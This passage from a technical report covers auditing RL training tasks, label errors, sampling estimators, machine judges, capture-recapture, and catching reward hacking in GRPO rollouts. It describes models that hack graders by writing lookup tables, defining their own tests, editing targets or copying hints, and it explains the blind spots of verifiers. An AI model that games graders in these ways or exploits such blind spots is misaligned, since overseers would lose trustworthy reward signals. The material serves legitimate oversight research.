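They also tested how the errors affect training by training two copies of an 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO, one on the original answers and one on the recalculated ones. On the 50 cases with physicians' answers, the first copy scored 38.4% and the second 51.9%. The gap was 8.7 points on the 887 settled cases, where the recalculated answers also served as the answer key, and about one point on other medical tests. The recalculated answers differed from the physicians' answers in 13 of the 50 cases, so a machine screen can improve training rewards while still making many mistakes.

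### When a model has learned the errors

Screening works much less well if the model has learned from the labels it is checking. RVL-CDIP contains 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against tobacco companies, each with one of 16 labels such as "letter", "memo" or "invoice". *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, October 2026) compared a machine screen with a complete human review. Seven student volunteers inspected every page over about two years, and the project lead rechecked every label they rejected or doubted. They found that about 10.5% of the labels were wrong.

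The machine screen was confident learning, a method that trains a model on the labels and flags items whose labels conflict with the model's predictions. Larson and Leach tried it with eleven models on the 40,000 test pages, where people had rejected or were unsure about 11.8% of the labels.

| Measure | Result across the eleven models |
|---|---|
| Estimated share of wrong labels | 2.0–6.0% |
| Share of flagged pages with a wrong label | 40–57% |
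| Share of all wrong labels that were flagged | 10.5–22.8% |

About half of the flags were right, so the method would help someone find a few errors quickly. But it missed more than three-quarters of the wrong labels and badly underestimated how many there were. LayoutLMv3, the most accurate of the eleven models, found the smallest share of the wrong labels.

Confident learning relies on errors being rare, so that a model trained on the labels learns the right categories and its predictions differ from the wrong labels. Here the errors were common and followed patterns. Of the 3,878 pages wrongly labelled "letter", 3,253 were memos. A model trained on thousands of memos labelled "letter" learns to classify such memos as letters, so its predictions match the wrong labels.

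A placeholder page reading "IMAGE NOT AVAILABLE ONLINE" appears 54 times in the test set, and 43 of those copies are wrongly labeled "advertisement". All 45 classifiers that Larson and Leach trained on the original labels classified all 54 copies as advertisements. Disagreement between model and label therefore could not reveal the 43 errors, and using more models of the same kind would not have helped.

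A random sample gave a far better estimate of the error rate. In earlier work, Larson and colleagues had people review 1,000 training pages from each category and found that 9.8% of the labels were wrong or were only one of several valid choices. A later review of all the training pages found 10.45%. The sample estimate was slightly low, by more than chance would explain, perhaps because reviewers recognise some patterns only after seeing many similar pages.

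Gemini had two advantages on the medical benchmark. It had not trained on that answer key for the audit, and it could look up published scoring rules. But RVL-CDIP came without a written definition of its categories. A team screening training tasks should therefore avoid using a model trained on the rewards under audit, because that model may have learned to treat a grader's mistakes as correct. The team should also give the screening model a written standard to apply.

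### Giving every task a known chance of review

The OpenAI and MedCalc-Bench audits gave unflagged cases no chance of human review, so their results say nothing about how many flaws those cases contain. A team can favour risky tasks and still estimate the total if it gives every task a known chance of review, *p*, that is greater than zero. Each flawed task that reviewers find then counts as 1/*p* tasks:

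estimated flawed tasks = Σ 1/*p*, added up over the flawed tasks found

A flawed task with *p* = 1/5 has a one in five chance of adding 5 to the total and otherwise adds nothing, so it adds 1 on average. This holds for any value of *p*, so the estimate is right on average however bad the risk scores are.

Suppose the screen sorts the 6,000 tasks into three bands. The bands contain 1,200 flawed tasks in all, though the team doesn't know that.

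| Risk band | Tasks | Flawed | *p* | Expected reviews | Expected finds | Each find counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 300 | 180 | 1/5 | 60 | 36 | 5 |
| Medium | 1,200 | 420 | 1/30 | 40 | 14 | 30 |
| Low | 4,500 | 600 | 1/150 | 30 | 4 | 150 |

Reviewers find 54 flawed tasks among the 130 they check, about twice as many as they would find in 130 equally likely draws. The raw rate of 42% is therefore far too high as an estimate for all tasks. Weighting each flawed task by the inverse of its chance of being reviewed gives the correct total, 36 × 5 + 14 × 30 + 4 × 150 = 1,200.

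Most of the uncertainty in the estimate comes from the low band. Finding five flawed tasks there instead of four would raise the estimate by 150, while finding one more in the high band would raise it by only 5. If a computer draws each task independently with probability *p*, each flawed task contributes (1 − *p*)/*p* to the variance of the estimate. This contribution is 4 at *p* = 1/5, 149 at *p* = 1/150 and 899 at *p* = 1/900. Adding up the contributions of the 1,200 flawed tasks gives the margins below.

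| Plan for 130 reviews | *p* in high, medium and low bands | Expected finds | 95% margin, in tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1/46 in each | 26 | ±460 |
| Slight preference | 1/10, 1/30, 1/75 | 40 | ±470 |
| Strong preference | 1/5, 1/30, 1/150 | 54 | ±630 |
| Extreme preference | 1/4, 1/24, 1/900 | 63 | ±1,450 |

Slightly favoring risky tasks finds 50% more flaws with almost no loss of precision. The extreme plan finds 63 flaws but makes the estimate unreliable, because it leaves only about five reviews for the low band, and in about half of all draws those reviews find no flaws. In those draws the estimate averages 600, and a margin calculated only from the flaws found would be about ±200, even though a single flaw found in the low band would add 900 to the estimate.

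With rarer flaws and a good risk score, favouring risky items can make the estimate more precise as well. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues set each post's chance of selection in proportion to

views × (risk score^γ + ε)

The exponent γ controls how heavily the sampling is weighted towards risky posts, and the small constant ε keeps every post's chance of selection above zero. Posts without a score receive a typical one, so new content stays in the sample.

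They simulated 300,000 posts, of which 0.5% broke a rule, and drew samples of 10,000. Raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Raising γ to 2 narrowed the interval by a further 15% or so, but at 4 it was 2.9 times as wide as at 1. They recommend the smallest γ that yields enough violations. In a year of daily use, weighting by risk score raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11, depending on the policy.

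A worse risk score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. When Dobi and colleagues degraded the scores in their simulation, the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth, while the interval widened by 27% in one case and 63% in a more severe one. The team should record each task's *p* before the draw, because nobody can calculate the weight later without it.

### Correcting a machine judge with human labels

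A team might also have a judging model assess all 6,000 tasks and use people only to measure the judge's mistakes. The earlier formula for the flaw rate that imperfect reviewers report also applies to a judge, and the team can solve it for the true share of flawed tasks, θ:

θ = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Here *q* is the share of all tasks that the judge flags, *s* is the share of flawed tasks it flags, and *f* is the share of sound tasks it flags.

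For example, if the judge flags 70% of flawed tasks, 20% of sound tasks and 30% of tasks overall, the true share of flawed tasks is (0.30 − 0.20) / (0.70 − 0.20) = 20%. In a set of 6,000 tasks, counting every flagged task as flawed would give 1,800 flawed tasks instead of 1,200.

But the team has to estimate *s* and *f* from human labels, and dividing by a small difference between them magnifies any error in those estimates. If *f* were 15%, the same 30% would mean a true rate of 27%, and if *f* were 25%, it would mean 11%. Measuring *s* and *f* on the 150 randomly reviewed tasks, of which 30 are flawed and 120 sound, leaves a margin of error of about ±13 percentage points on the true rate. Using this judge makes the estimate worse, because counting the flawed tasks in that sample gives a margin of ±6.4 points.

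Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, work out when a judge saves human labels. They compare the number needed for a plain random sample with the number needed to measure the judge's error rates, at equal precision and with an unlimited supply of machine verdicts:

savings ratio = θ(1 − θ)(*s* − *f*)² / [θ√(*s*(1 − *s*)) + (1 − θ)√(*f*(1 − *f*))]²

A judge that scores above 1 reduces the number of labels needed. The judge in the example scores 0.24, so using it would require about four times as many labels as plain sampling. A judge that flagged 90% of flawed tasks and 5% of sound ones would score 2.1 and require about half as many labels as plain sampling.

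To see how often real judges pass this test, they had eight models judge one another's answers to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Only 6 of the 56 pairings scored above 1, and the best reached 1.45. On MMMU-Pro, which includes images, none scored above 1. These results are optimistic because the calculation leaves out the labeling people would have to do to find enough right and wrong answers to test the judge on.

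A judge can be accurate overall and still be poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly but scored only 0.25 on the test. About 80.5% of those answers were right, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been nearly as accurate. The same problem arises with training tasks if most of them are sound.

Machine costs matter less for this team. In the six successful pairings, the judge became cheaper than plain sampling once a human label cost more than a threshold that ranged from about $0.09 to $21.55. A 45-minute review at $100 an hour costs $75, which is above all six thresholds, although a machine would also cost more to judge a whole task than a multiple-choice answer.

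A judge that is too weak to replace random sampling can still improve it. Suppose people find flaws in 20% of the random sample, and the judge flags 36% of the sampled tasks but only 30% of the whole set. The sample probably contains more than its share of flawed tasks, so the team should lower its estimate:

20% + 0.4 × (30% − 36%) = 17.6%

The weight of 0.4 reflects how closely this judge's verdicts follow people's, and a judge whose verdicts were unrelated to people's would get a weight of 0. This is a form of prediction-powered inference, in which a small set of human labels corrects a large set of machine predictions. With the example judge, it narrows the margin from ±6.4 to about ±5.8 points, as much as about 35 more reviews would, or 26 hours of reviewing. A weight of 1 would widen the margin to ±7.3. Choi and colleagues caution that estimating the weight from few human labels can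 itself add a lot of uncertainty.

Estimates of *s* and *f* are also unstable when there are few human labels. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the judge's error rates and the true rate together, and keep the error rates within a range that is plausible given the human labels. This adds a little bias but makes the estimates vary less. It reduced the average squared error by up to about 9%, or 30% when they also grouped cases by the judge's confidence.

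All these corrections assume that the judge makes mistakes at the same rate on the human-checked tasks as on the rest. This assumption fails if people check only the tasks the judge flagged, because those tasks include none of the flaws it missed. A second machine judge can't replace the human labels, since judges can share mistakes. Dobi and colleagues have people check a random subset of the sample their model labels, so the measured error rates apply to the content they are estimating.

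## Spending checks while training is under way

A task stays the same until somebody edits it, so the team can review it at any time before the run and get the same answer. Once training starts, the team can also check individual rollouts, but timing matters because each rollout affects the model in the next update. If a reviewer discovers a day later that the grader accepted a lookup table, the model has already become more likely to write another. Later updates can counteract this, or the team can return to a saved copy and repeat the lost training.

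The checks also change which exploits there are to find. Once a model stops using one exploit, it may turn to another, so last week's rollouts can be a poor guide to this week's.

### 25,000 rollouts per update

People can't read rollouts as fast as a large run produces them. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes training at Xiaomi in which each update used 25,088 rollouts, 16 for each of 1,568 prompts. On coding tasks, a model-based agent examined all of a task's rollouts together, reading the submitted code and running extra checks. This took about 2,000 seconds per task with Claude Opus 5 and about 600 with a model Xiaomi trained for the job. If all 1,568 prompts were coding tasks, checking one update at the faster rate would take 261 machine hours, close to the team's whole budget of 300 reviewer hours. Xiaomi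 keeps up by running the checks while the model is still working on other tasks.

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's report on the resulting models, gives examples of what such checks look for. In one rollout, the model had to fix a bug in the testing tool pytest, so it installed a newer release and looked for the fix there. Before training, Xiaomi had another agent attack the environments and repaired them until the agent found no more exploits. The company still audited rollouts throughout the run, as Zarov and colleagues did for Avalon-M1. When the checking agent confirmed a hack, it set the reward to zero before the rollouts were compared in training. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of rollouts, but that figure excludes any the agent missed.

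### Why a lone success gets the largest push

The value of checking a rollout depends on how training uses its reward. GRPO scores each rollout relative to the others in its group, so it pushes the model much harder towards a lone success than towards one success among many.

Suppose the grader accepts *k* of the *K* rollouts in a group, giving each accepted one a reward of *a* and each rejected one *b*. An accepted rollout then beats the group's mean by (*a* − *b*)(*K* − *k*)/*K*. The standard deviation is (*a* − *b*)√(*k*(*K* − *k*)/(*K*(*K* − 1))), using the common version that divides by *K* − 1. Dividing the first expression by the second gives

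advantage of an accepted rollout = √((*K* − 1)(*K* − *k*) / (*Kk*))

The rewards *a* and *b* cancel, so only the number of accepted rollouts matters. For groups of 16:

| Accepted rollouts | Advantage of each | Advantage of all of them together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 1.68 | 6.71 |
| 8 | 0.97 | 7.75 |
| 12 | 0.56 | 6.71 |
| 15 | 0.25 | 3.75 |

Training therefore reinforces an uncaught hack 15 times as strongly when it is the only accepted rollout as when it is one of 15.

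### Checking the groups with the fewest passes first

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, turned this observation into a rule for allocating a limited number of checks. They assume two graders. The weak verifier is the ordinary training grader, which scores every rollout. The strong verifier is more reliable, but a team can run it on only some rollouts. It examines only rollouts the weak verifier accepted, so it can catch false accepts but not false rejects.

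At each training step, the method works as follows:

1. Count the accepted rollouts in the batch and set the budget at a fixed share of them, such as a third.
2. Sort the groups from the fewest accepted rollouts to the most, breaking ties at random.
3. Check every accepted rollout in a group before moving to the next, until a group no longer fits in the budget. Check that group with a probability that makes the spending right on average. If five checks remain and the group has eight accepted rollouts, the probability is 5/8.
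4. Give each caught hack a penalty, recalculate the advantages and update the model.

Every check takes the same effort, but catching a hack that is the only pass in its group corrects a much larger advantage than catching one among many passes. This favors checking the groups with the fewest passes first. That order could still be wrong if accepted rollouts in groups with many passes were much more likely to be hacks. Li and colleagues prove that it is the best order when the value of a check never rises with the number of passes, but their proof compares only rules that check whole groups, choose them by pass count and use a fixed penalty.

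The penalty is a reward of 2*b* − *a*, where *a* is the reward for passing and *b* is the reward for failing. It is as far below *b* as *a* is above it, so with rewards of 1 and 0, it is −1. Suppose a group of 16 attempts has four hacks and 12 failures. Without a check, each hack has an advantage of +1.68 and each failure has −0.56. If the team catches all four hacks and scores them 0, like the failures, all 16 rewards are equal and the group has no effect on the model. If the team scores them −1 instead, the advantages become −1.68 and +0.56, and training pushes the model away from the hack as strongly as it would have pushed towards it.

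### Results in two environments

Li and colleagues tested the method on two small models, each in a different environment. In the first, Qwen3-4B solves LeetCode programming problems. The model can define its own test function, which the weak verifier runs, while the strong verifier runs the problem's real tests. In the second, Countdown-Code, Qwen2.5-3B must combine given numbers to reach a target. It can cheat by changing the target in its own solution file, but the strong verifier compares its answer with the original numbers.

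All runs lasted 40 steps and started from a model that already hacked in about a quarter of its rollouts. The designs with checks used the same penalty and budget rule. The budget was 33% of accepted rollouts in LeetCode and 28% in Countdown-Code. The table shows how often the models hacked in the last ten steps.

| Choice of rollouts to check | LeetCode | Countdown-Code (one run) |
|---|---|---|
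| Groups with the fewest passes first | 0–0.2% | 0.1% |
| Groups in random order | 36–52% | 50% |
| Single rollouts at random | 46–56% | Not reported |
| No checks | 53% (one run) | Not reported |

In LeetCode, checking the groups with the fewest passes first also took about half as many checks as either random design, because the budget is a share of accepted rollouts and fewer rollouts were accepted as hacking disappeared. Even in the first five steps, 55–63% of its checks caught a hack, compared with 44–46% when the groups came in random order.

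The difference persisted on LeetCode problems outside the training set, where models from the random-order runs hacked 49–62% of the time and the others at most 0.3%. Both groups of models solved about the same number of these problems. In Countdown-Code, checking the fewest passes first raised the share of correct answers by 5.3 percentage points in the one run that compared the two designs.

Counting only hacks understates how far the exploit spread. By the end of the random-order LeetCode runs, 84–95% of responses, including nearly all the correct ones, defined their own tests. A correct solution that also tampers with the tests passes the strong verifier and earns the full reward, so training reinforces the tampering too. Human reviewers should therefore record tampering even when the work is correct.

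Choosing which groups to check first only helped when the penalty for caught hacks was strong enough. At each step, Li and colleagues checked the eight groups with the fewest passes. When they scored caught hacks as ordinary failures, 46% of late rollouts were hacks, no better than the 42% with eight random groups. With the stronger penalty, only 0.04% were hacks. Three runs that scored hacks as failures still had hacking rates of 1–21%, even though every accepted rollout was checked. Xiaomi also scores confirmed hacks as failures, but it repaired many leaks as well, so we can't tell from its low rate of confirmed hacks whether that penalty would be enough elsewhere.

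Checking too few rollouts also failed to prevent hacking. With a check budget of 10% of accepted rollouts, the late hacking rate was 40% and 45% in two LeetCode runs. With a 20% budget, the rate was below 0.3% in both.

### Predicting which designs will work

Li and colleagues also tried to predict a run's result before training began. They used the starting model's rollouts on about 1,000 prompts to calculate the net advantage its hacks would have under a given checking design. They predicted that hacking would persist, meaning that it would make up at least 10% of late rollouts, if the net advantage was positive, and that it would fall below 2% if the net advantage was negative.

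The sign of this total gave the right answer in 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 for which they had recorded a prediction beforehand. The six failures were:

- Two runs in which they expected hacking to disappear ended at 2.2% and 3.4%, just above the threshold.
- In one run where they expected hacking to persist, it fell for about 15 steps, then rose again and ended at 7.9%.
- Three runs used a penalty of −11.5 instead of −2.5. The calculation predicted that hacking would disappear, but it persisted in both runs that checked whole groups and reached 13.7% in one that checked single rollouts.

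The success rate of 33 in 39 may not hold for new designs, because many of the runs repeat the same design with a different random seed. Li and colleagues also did not compare their predictions with a simple rule of thumb.

The size of the total was also a poor guide to which design would do best. One pilot, which started later in the original run, tested a rule that chose how many rollouts to check in each group. This rule made the total more negative than checking the fewest passes first did, but it left 48% late hacking instead of 31%. Neither design suppressed hacking, although the same 20% budget had worked from the earlier starting point. This is only one pilot, but it suggests that waiting makes hacking harder to remove.

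### Estimating the errors can require the opposite order

In the blog post *Audit the group, not the patch*, Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman (2026) also ask which groups to check. According to Li and colleagues, Sakib and colleagues favour groups with more passes because they want to estimate accurately what a full check would have found. They used a fixed set of coding-agent rollouts and did not train a model.

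A simplified example shows how counting wrong rewards can conflict with stopping the model from learning a hack. Suppose the accepted rollouts in a group of 16 are either all hacks, with a probability of 30%, or all correct. One group has a single accepted rollout and another has 12, so the number of wrong rewards is either 0 or 1 in the first group and either 0 or 12 in the second. The variance of that number is 144 times as large in the second group, which takes only 12 times as many checks, so each check there removes 12 times as much variance. A team that wants to count wrong rewards therefore gains more from checking the second group. But a team that wants to stop the model from learning the hack gains more from checking the first, where each check can correct an advantage of 3.75, compared with 0.56 in the second.

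The two goals don't always conflict. Li and colleagues set the chance of checking each group to reduce the variance of the corrected advantages, and the result favoured groups with few passes. The best order for estimation therefore depends on what the team wants to estimate.

An unbiased estimate can also be a poor basis for training. Li and colleagues tested two corrections that match a full check on average. Both use the same inverse weighting that makes a risk-weighted sample representative. One checks single rollouts at random and enlarges the penalty for each hack it catches to make up for the hacks it doesn't check. With 28% of accepted rollouts checked in Countdown-Code, a caught hack scores −5.94 instead of −0.8. The other, from Sakib and colleagues, checks whole groups at random and enlarges the resulting change in their advantages.

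In Countdown-Code, both corrections reduced late hacking to at most 2.2%, so random checks can work if the correction is large enough. But the resulting models solved fewer new problems. Checking the groups with the fewest passes first gave accuracy 6.1–11.8 points higher than the first correction and 8.0–11.5 points higher than the second, in three runs each. A full check came within about two points of this accuracy but used 3.6 times as many checks. The corrections have the same average effect as a full check, so Li and colleagues attribute the lost accuracy to the corrections' randomness. In one run, giving groups with few passes a higher chance of selection recovered most of the loss.

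On LeetCode, they found no difference in accuracy between their method and the group correction. This is weak evidence that the two work equally well, because accuracy there barely changed even when hacking was widespread.

### How reward can rise while correctness falls

All these designs rely on the strong verifier for information that the training log lacks. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse what a team can learn without that verifier. They assume a fixed grader that accepts all correct work and some hacks. If *p* is the share of rollouts accepted and *q* is the share of accepted rollouts that are hacks, the share of correct rollouts is *p*(1 − *q*).

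Suppose acceptance rises from 50% to 60% while the hacked share of accepted rollouts rises from 20% to 40%. The average reward improves, but the share of correct rollouts falls from 40% to 36%. In general, correctness falls whenever the loss from a growing hacked share exceeds the gain from higher acceptance:

*p* × (rate of change of *q*) > (1 − *q*) × (rate of change of *p*)

Moya and colleagues identify two influences on the share of accepted work that is hacked. Hacks contribute to each update in proportion to this share, so training tends to favour them more as they become more common. Learning the features that separate correct work from rejected work can also raise or lower this share. For example, if correct solutions are shorter than rejected ones and hacks are shorter still, a model that learns to write short solutions also moves towards hacks.

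They also prove that the training record alone can't reveal this in general. The median task could have two versions. In one, the function must work on any list. In the other, only the three tested lists will ever occur, so a lookup table is a valid solution. The grader returns the same rewards in both cases, and the model therefore receives the same updates. The logs are identical, so no program that reads only the logs can determine whether the lookup table is a hack. The proof doesn't cover monitors given more information about the task, such as a rule that honest work never involves opening the grader's files.

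Moya and colleagues tested the value of audits on a model with half a billion parameters. The model had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, but the grader checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so copying it earned the reward. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the grader accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. When audits checked whether a random quarter of the accepted answers were correct, the trained model got 95.2% right. Auditing all accepted answers raised this to 97.2%.

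Projected audit correction leaves the grader's rewards unchanged and adds a separate adjustment that makes audited hacks less likely. It removes any part of the adjustment that would change how fast total acceptance grows, so that any probability hacks lose goes to correct answers. This holds exactly only for idealised training with tiny steps and perfect measurements.

The method did much worse when Li and colleagues tried it in Countdown-Code. The original version ruined the model in one step, and an adapted version ended with 65% hacking. Removing the restriction on total acceptance reduced that to 15%. Each result comes from a single run, and Moya and colleagues' guarantees don't cover the adapted version. Still, the results suggest that the success on the digit task may not extend to other models and tasks.

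### What carries over to human reviewers

The strong verifiers in both studies were programs. Li and colleagues used 1,385 checks in one successful LeetCode run of 40 steps, which took about two hours. To keep up, human reviewers would have needed to check 35 rollouts every three minutes. At an assumed ten minutes per rollout, the checks would have taken them 231 hours, more than three-quarters of the team's budget, for a short run on a small model. The team therefore can't expect human labels to suppress hacking as the programs did in these experiments.

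Human reviewers also make more mistakes than the experiments allow for. If they recognise 60% of hacks, the other 40% keep their full advantage. If they consistently miss one kind of hack, penalising the rest will push the model towards that kind. Li and colleagues warn of the same effect with any strong verifier that has blind spots. If the team builds an automatic strong verifier, people could check for blind spots by reading a random sample of its verdicts, including those on rollouts it passed.

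If people can read only a few rollouts, a good choice is a lone accepted rollout on a task the model usually fails, because it influences the model more than one of many successes would.

A person who finds a hack can often repair the grader as well as penalise the rollout. The repair corrects the reward for every later rollout that uses the same exploit. If all the accepted rollouts in a group exploit the same flaw, one review can deal with all of them, so its value depends on their combined advantage. In a group of 16, the combined advantage is 7.75 when the grader accepts eight rollouts and 3.75 when it accepts one or 15. If flaws are equally likely in every task, a reviewer looking for graders to repair should therefore start with tasks whose pass rate is near 50%. Tasks with few passes should come first only if their accepted rollouts are much more likely to be hacks.

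The benefit of a repair also depends on how much training remains. For a spreadsheet task with 500 planned rollouts, repairing the grader after 50 protects the other 450, while repairing it after 400 protects only 100.

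## Estimating undiscovered flaws from the overlap between reviewers

A second, independent review of the same tasks can show roughly how many flaws reviewers miss. The more the two reviewers' findings overlap, the fewer flaws probably remain undiscovered. Capture-recapture uses this overlap to estimate the total number of flaws.

### From counting deer to counting flaws

The method comes from wildlife research, as Briand, El Emam and colleagues explain in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*. Suppose a biologist catches 50 deer, marks them and lets them go. After they have mixed with the rest of the herd, the biologist catches 40 deer, and 10 are marked. Since a quarter of the second catch is marked, the 50 marked deer are probably about a quarter of a herd of about 200. Surveys of people work the same way. According to *Population Size Estimation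 From Capture-Recapture Studies Using shinyrecap*, survey workers hand out something memorable, such as a bright rubber bracelet, and in a second round ask people whether they received one.

In an audit, the flaws on reviewer A's list are the marked deer, and reviewer B's list is the second catch. If B finds half of A's flaws, B probably finds about half of all flaws, so the total is about twice the number on B's list. Let A find n₁ flaws and B find n₂, with m on both lists, and let N be the unknown total. B found a share m/n₁ of A's flaws. If B also found that share of all the flaws, then n₂ = N × m/n₁, and so

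N = n₁ × n₂ / m

This is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate. The reviewers don't have to be equally good. If A detects a share p₁ of the flaws and B a share p₂, then on average n₁ is Np₁, n₂ is Np₂ and m is Np₁p₂, so p₁ and p₂ cancel out of the formula.

Suppose the team gives 80 of its 150 randomly drawn tasks to a second reviewer, which takes another 60 hours. A finds 24 flaws in them, B finds 20, and 12 are on both lists. Together they have found 24 + 20 − 12 = 32 distinct flaws, and the estimated total is 24 × 20 / 12 = 40. A found 12 of B's 20 flaws, which puts A's detection probability at 60%, and B found 12 of A's 24, which puts B's at 50%. Both would therefore miss 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of the flaws, or 8 of the estimated 40.

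### Chapman's correction

With small numbers, the Lincoln-Petersen estimate is too high on average, because m is in the denominator. If chance had reduced the overlap from 12 to 8, the estimate would have risen by 20, to 60. If chance had increased the overlap to 16, the estimate would have fallen by only 10, to 30. In 1951 the statistician Douglas Chapman proposed a correction:

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

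*Bias correction in multiple-systems estimation* (2023) notes that Chapman called the result "essentially unbiased" when both lists are large enough compared with N. For the two reviewers, it gives 25 × 21 / 13 − 1 = 39.4, so about 7 flaws remain unfound. The usual estimate of its variance is

variance = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)(n₁ − m)(n₂ − m) / [(m + 1)²(m + 2)]

which is 25 × 21 × 12 × 8 / (13² × 14) = 21.3. The standard error is the square root, about 4.6.

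Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a range of 30 to 48, but the reviewers have already found 32 flaws, so the lower end is impossible. Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*, prefer an interval calculated on a logarithmic scale, which always stays above the number found. Here it runs from 34 to 61, so the reviewers may have missed between 2 and 29 flaws.

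The variance formula can also fail badly. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012) warns that it needs a large overlap to be accurate, especially when one searcher finds almost nothing that the other missed. If B had found only 12 flaws, all already on A's list, the formulas would give a total of 24 with a standard error of zero. If instead the two lists had no flaw in common, Lincoln-Petersen would require dividing by zero, and Chapman's formula would give 524.

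Larger counts make the estimate more reliable. George Pólya suggested the same formula for two proofreaders in the 1970s, and *Cardinalities in proofreading* (Klazar, 2025) proves that its relative error shrinks as the number of flaws grows. But the proven guarantee is very loose. For reviewers who detect 60% and 50% of flaws, it requires about 100,000 flaws to ensure that 95% of estimates fall within 10% of the true value.

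### From 80 tasks to 6,000

The 39.4 flaws are in the 80 reviewed tasks, which is 0.49 per task. At that rate, the whole set of 6,000 tasks would contain about 2,950 flaws (not flawed tasks).

This step works only because the 80 tasks are a random sample. If the team had chosen the 80 with the most suspicious rewards, it could still use the overlap to estimate how many flaws the reviewers had missed in those tasks, but it could not extend that estimate to the other 5,920.

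For this projection, the team has to count a flaw once for every task it affects. About five of the 80 tasks will come from the spreadsheet family, so counting the blank-cell bug in each of them and multiplying by 75 gives 375 flaws, close to the true 400. Counting the bug only once would give 75. But a reviewer who spots the bug in one spreadsheet task will spot it in the others too, so counting it in every task makes the standard error too small.

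The projection also adds sampling error, because another 80 tasks would have held a different number of flaws. Even if flaws were scattered at random among the tasks, the range would be about 1,800 to 4,100, and clustering within tasks and families makes it wider. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026), for example, describes two automated searches of a sample of 2,000 prediction markets, which flagged 49 and 56 markets with 30 in common. Chapman's formula estimates a total of 91, or 4.5% of the sample, with a range of 3.9% to 5.2%. That range covers only what the two searches may have missed within the 2,000. If the sample was random, sampling error widens the range to about 3.4% to 5.7% for all the markets it came from.

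The team can also combine a random sample with flaws it has found in other ways. Doerfler and colleagues studied this design for disease counts. In their example, hospitals report some recurrences of breast cancer, and staff also check the medical records of 200 patients drawn at random. The hospital reports don't need to be representative, because a patient's chance of being in the random sample doesn't depend on whether a hospital reported a recurrence.

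Suppose targeted reviews have already confirmed flaws in 200 tasks. The random sample of 150 happens to include 5 of these, and its reviewers find flaws in 25 others. Outside the 200 known tasks there are 5,800 tasks, of which the sample contains 145, so each sampled task represents 40. The estimate is

200 + 25 × 40 = 1,200 flawed tasks

Doerfler and colleagues' formula gives the estimate a standard error of about 180, compared with 194 for the random sample alone and nearly 350 for Chapman's estimate from the same two lists. But their method assumes that the random reviews are always right. If the reviewers miss 40% of flawed tasks, they find 15 new ones instead of 25, and the estimate falls to 800.

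### Five assumptions

The two-reviewer estimate assumes that the set of flaws stays fixed, that the reviewers work independently, that every flaw is equally easy to find, that the team matches the two lists correctly, and that every finding is real. The table shows how the example changes when each assumption other than equal detectability fails. The counts are A's findings, B's findings and the overlap.

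| What goes wrong | Counts | Chapman estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24, 20, 12 | 39.4 |
| The team repairs 6 of A's flaws before B starts | 24, 17, 9 | 44.0 |
| A tells B about 6 flaws that B had missed | 24, 26, 18 | 34.5 |
| The team treats 3 pairs of different flaws as the same | 24, 20, 15 | 31.8 |
| The team overlooks 3 real matches | 24, 20, 9 | 51.5 |
| Each reviewer also reports 4 flaws that aren't real | 28, 24, 12 | 54.8 |

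The estimate assumes that the set of flaws stays the same between reviews. Briand and colleagues consider this assumption safe in software inspections, because all the inspectors read the same document. It is less safe in an audit where engineers repair graders as soon as someone reports a bug. If they fix a flaw before the second reviewer looks, that reviewer can't find it, so the overlap shrinks and the estimate rises.

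Reviewers who share findings instead of working independently make a review look more complete than it is. In the table, A's tip reduces the estimated number of unfound flaws from 7 to between 2 and 3, although nobody has found anything new.

Reviewers who never speak can still miss the same things. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, shows how much this matters with a different hidden quantity, the actions of AI agents that are missing from every log. In each run, two kinds of log lost entries during the same outage. An estimate from the overlap between those two logs was about 54 actions too low on average, in runs of 316 to 353 actions, and its 95% interval contained the true number in only 10 of 277 runs. Theodoro's main estimate compared the logs with a record of the system's final state, which missed actions for other reasons, and its interval was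 right in 269 of the 277. (Technical checks had excluded another 23 runs.)

Two AI reviewers are particularly likely to share blind spots. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined three language models' verdicts on 84 cases where one judging model had made a confident error. The language models repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, against about 121 expected. This may be because some of the reference labels did not follow the written criteria. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), language models listing the limitations of research papers tended to name the same ones, while human experts generally named different ones. A large overlap between two models' findings is therefore weak evidence that few flaws remain.

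Reviewers who specialize in different kinds of flaws create the opposite problem, an estimate that is too high. Suppose a set contains 30 false accepts and 30 false rejects. Reviewer A detects 70% of the false accepts and 10% of the false rejects, and reviewer B does the reverse. Each finds 24 flaws on average, but only about 4 are on both lists, so the Lincoln-Petersen estimate is about 137 flaws instead of 60.

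Two lists can't show whether the reviewers were independent, because that depends on the number of flaws neither found. The team can at least test how much the assumption matters. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, derive the estimate from the odds ratio α, which is 1 if the two reviewers' findings are independent and higher if they tend to find the same flaws:

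unfound flaws = α × (found by A only) × (found by B only) / (found by both)

In the example this is α × 12 × 8 / 12, or 8α. If α were 2, there would be 16 unfound flaws and 48 in total.

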